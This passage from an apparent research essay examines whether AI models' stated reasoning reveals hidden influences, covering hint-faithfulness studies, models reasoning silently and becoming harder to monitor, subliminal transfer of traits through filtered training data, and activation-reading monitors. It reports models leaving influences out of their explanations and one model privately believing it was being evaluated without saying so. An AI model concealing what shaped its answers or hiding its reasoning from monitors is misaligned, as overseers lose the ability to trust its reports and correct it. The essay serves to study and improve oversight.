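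Some of the answers counted as influenced by a hint may have changed for other reasons. If a model abandons a right answer just because the prompt is different, it will choose the hinted option about one time in three, and its explanation then omits nothing by not mentioning the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, since a model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, and that argument would then be part of what produced the answer.

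A critic can catch many more hidden influences if it sees the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning that 12 open models wrote before answering with the answers they then gave to the user. Of 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the answer, and 11.8% in neither. A critic that saw just the answers would have missed about two thirds of the influences. In a refinement loop, the critic often receives only the plan and its official explanation, so adding the reasoning would be a simple improvement. The critic would also need an instruction to look for reasons that the theory doesn't supply, because a reason such as "An expert prefers this option" doesn't make a plan break any rule.

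This remedy may become less effective. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that stronger base models reason better without writing anything down, and they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as OpenAI's models grow more intelligent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

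Hints are also an easy case, because the model could quote them from the prompt. The leaning towards Ben isn't written anywhere. Even a model that reported every hint might be unable to report a habit it learned in training, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model can report such habits.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers can use refined plans to train other models, as Leventov proposed. The critic would then filter the training data, but experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that it may let through influences that are not visible in the text of the plans.

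Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, learns from the remaining lists by fine-tuning. It never sees the prompt about cats.
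5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where both models start with the same parameters. In that case, the teacher is the starting model plus some change that makes it favor cats. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject, its parameters tend to move in a direction similar to that change, so the student can come to favor cats too.

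This fits the finding that the effect is much stronger between copies of one model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model produced a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same data named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for three animals. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models with different architectures. In 14% of those runs, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student, typically by 2.5 points. With identical models, it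 did so in 97% of runs, typically by 35 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies carry the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers with random draws at the same frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Similar earlier experiments on chat models had removed most of it. Where frequencies do carry the preference, no single list contains anything suspicious, so a critic that examines training examples one at a time has the same trouble with them as with Ben's shifts.

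*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested text that is closer to a plan than number lists are. A teacher model that had learned to count letters in words answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student built on the same model learned from these answers and became 16.8 points better at counting letters, or 32.5 points better in a variant where training changed only one part of each network. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve, and neither did a student from a different model family. Prose may still carry traits between families in other cases, as Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between them through filtered natural-language text.

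If nine refined rotas in ten put Ben on duty, a student model trained on them will learn by imitation to put Ben on duty, whatever model it is built on. Through subliminal learning, the student might also inherit leanings that appear in none of the plans, such as a view on an unrelated matter. This risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on its own refined output, because teacher and student then share a base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar transfer in models that process images, and warns against relying only on the content of generated data.

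The comparison has several weak points. In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave each teacher one strong trait and trained the students on one narrow kind of data. The filters only deleted examples, whereas a critique-and-revise loop also rewrites them. Rewriting might disturb the signal, or add to it if the same model does the rewriting.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model by training all its parameters, so the add-on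 can't fully explain the effect. When Roe and colleagues fine-tuned models on one another's free-form documents for several generations, most planted traits held steady or faded.

A developer can check for inherited leanings with a control like those in the experiments. The developer trains one student model on the refined plans and another on plans for the same situations from a model without the suspected leaning, then compares the two students' answers to unrelated questions. This works only for leanings that the developer thinks to ask about.

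### When conformity is enough

One could reply that a plan's origin doesn't matter if the plan conforms to the theory, as with the Blocksworld plan made by rolling dice. Likewise, a proof that passes Lean's checks is valid even if the model found it through a strange association.

The reply works only if there is a reliable way to check conformity and the theory covers everything the user cares about, so that any permitted plan is as good as any other. Blocksworld meets both conditions for someone who only wants the blocks in the right place. It fails the second for someone who also wants the hand to move as little as possible, because the rules allow pointless moves.

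When a theory is checkable, the explanation can sometimes be made faithful too. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. The program shows how the answer was produced, but not why the model chose that translation. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

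It is easy to check whether a rota follows the clinic's manuals, but the manuals don't cover how to share the night shifts, and the nurses presumably have views on that. Since the manuals permit only two rotas, the clinic can toss a coin or take turns, and the model's leaning no longer matters. This doesn't work when an ethics textbook is applied to a strike, because people may disagree about whether a plan conforms and nobody can list all the plans that do. A mediator could ask the model for five different plans and choose among them, but all five may share the same leaning.

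How much this matters depends partly on how many people use the same model. A human mediator who unknowingly favours unions affects a few dozen disputes, and other mediators will favour employers. If one model drafts the plans for thousands of disputes, its bias favours the same side every time, and each plan passes its review.

### Evidence from inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal an influence that the plan's explanation leaves out. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model. The first, $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words. The second, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making $R(V(h))$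 as close as possible to $h$, so the description has to carry information about $h$.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions of the model's activity indicated that it sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. They also revealed user traits that a model can infer from context, such as gender or occupation. The clinic lacks this kind of evidence. If such descriptions kept mentioning that Anna is a woman just before the model assigned the night shift, someone would have a reason to examine the rotas as a set.

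This would be a lead rather than proof, because a model can represent Anna's gender without using it to choose the rota. The descriptions became more informative during training, but that training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a description could be fluent and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Other tools for reading activations also produce errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one that picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

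In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and less on a complete account of how networks work. This is partly out of worry that models will leave more of their thinking unwritten, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates cases of unwanted behaviour, and understanding these often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Some influences may be easier to translate into words than others. A short description can mention a stereotype about women, but not the countless small influences that Leventov's alien world model would involve.

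The clinic can test for the leaning without access to the model's activations. It could request the same rota 100 times with the real names and 100 times with "Nurse 1" and "Nurse 2" instead, varying which nurse comes first. If Ben gets 90 shifts in the first set and the second set splits evenly, the names are affecting the choice, even if the explanations don't mention them. Someone must first suspect the names to run this test, and a readable description of the model's activations could prompt that suspicion.
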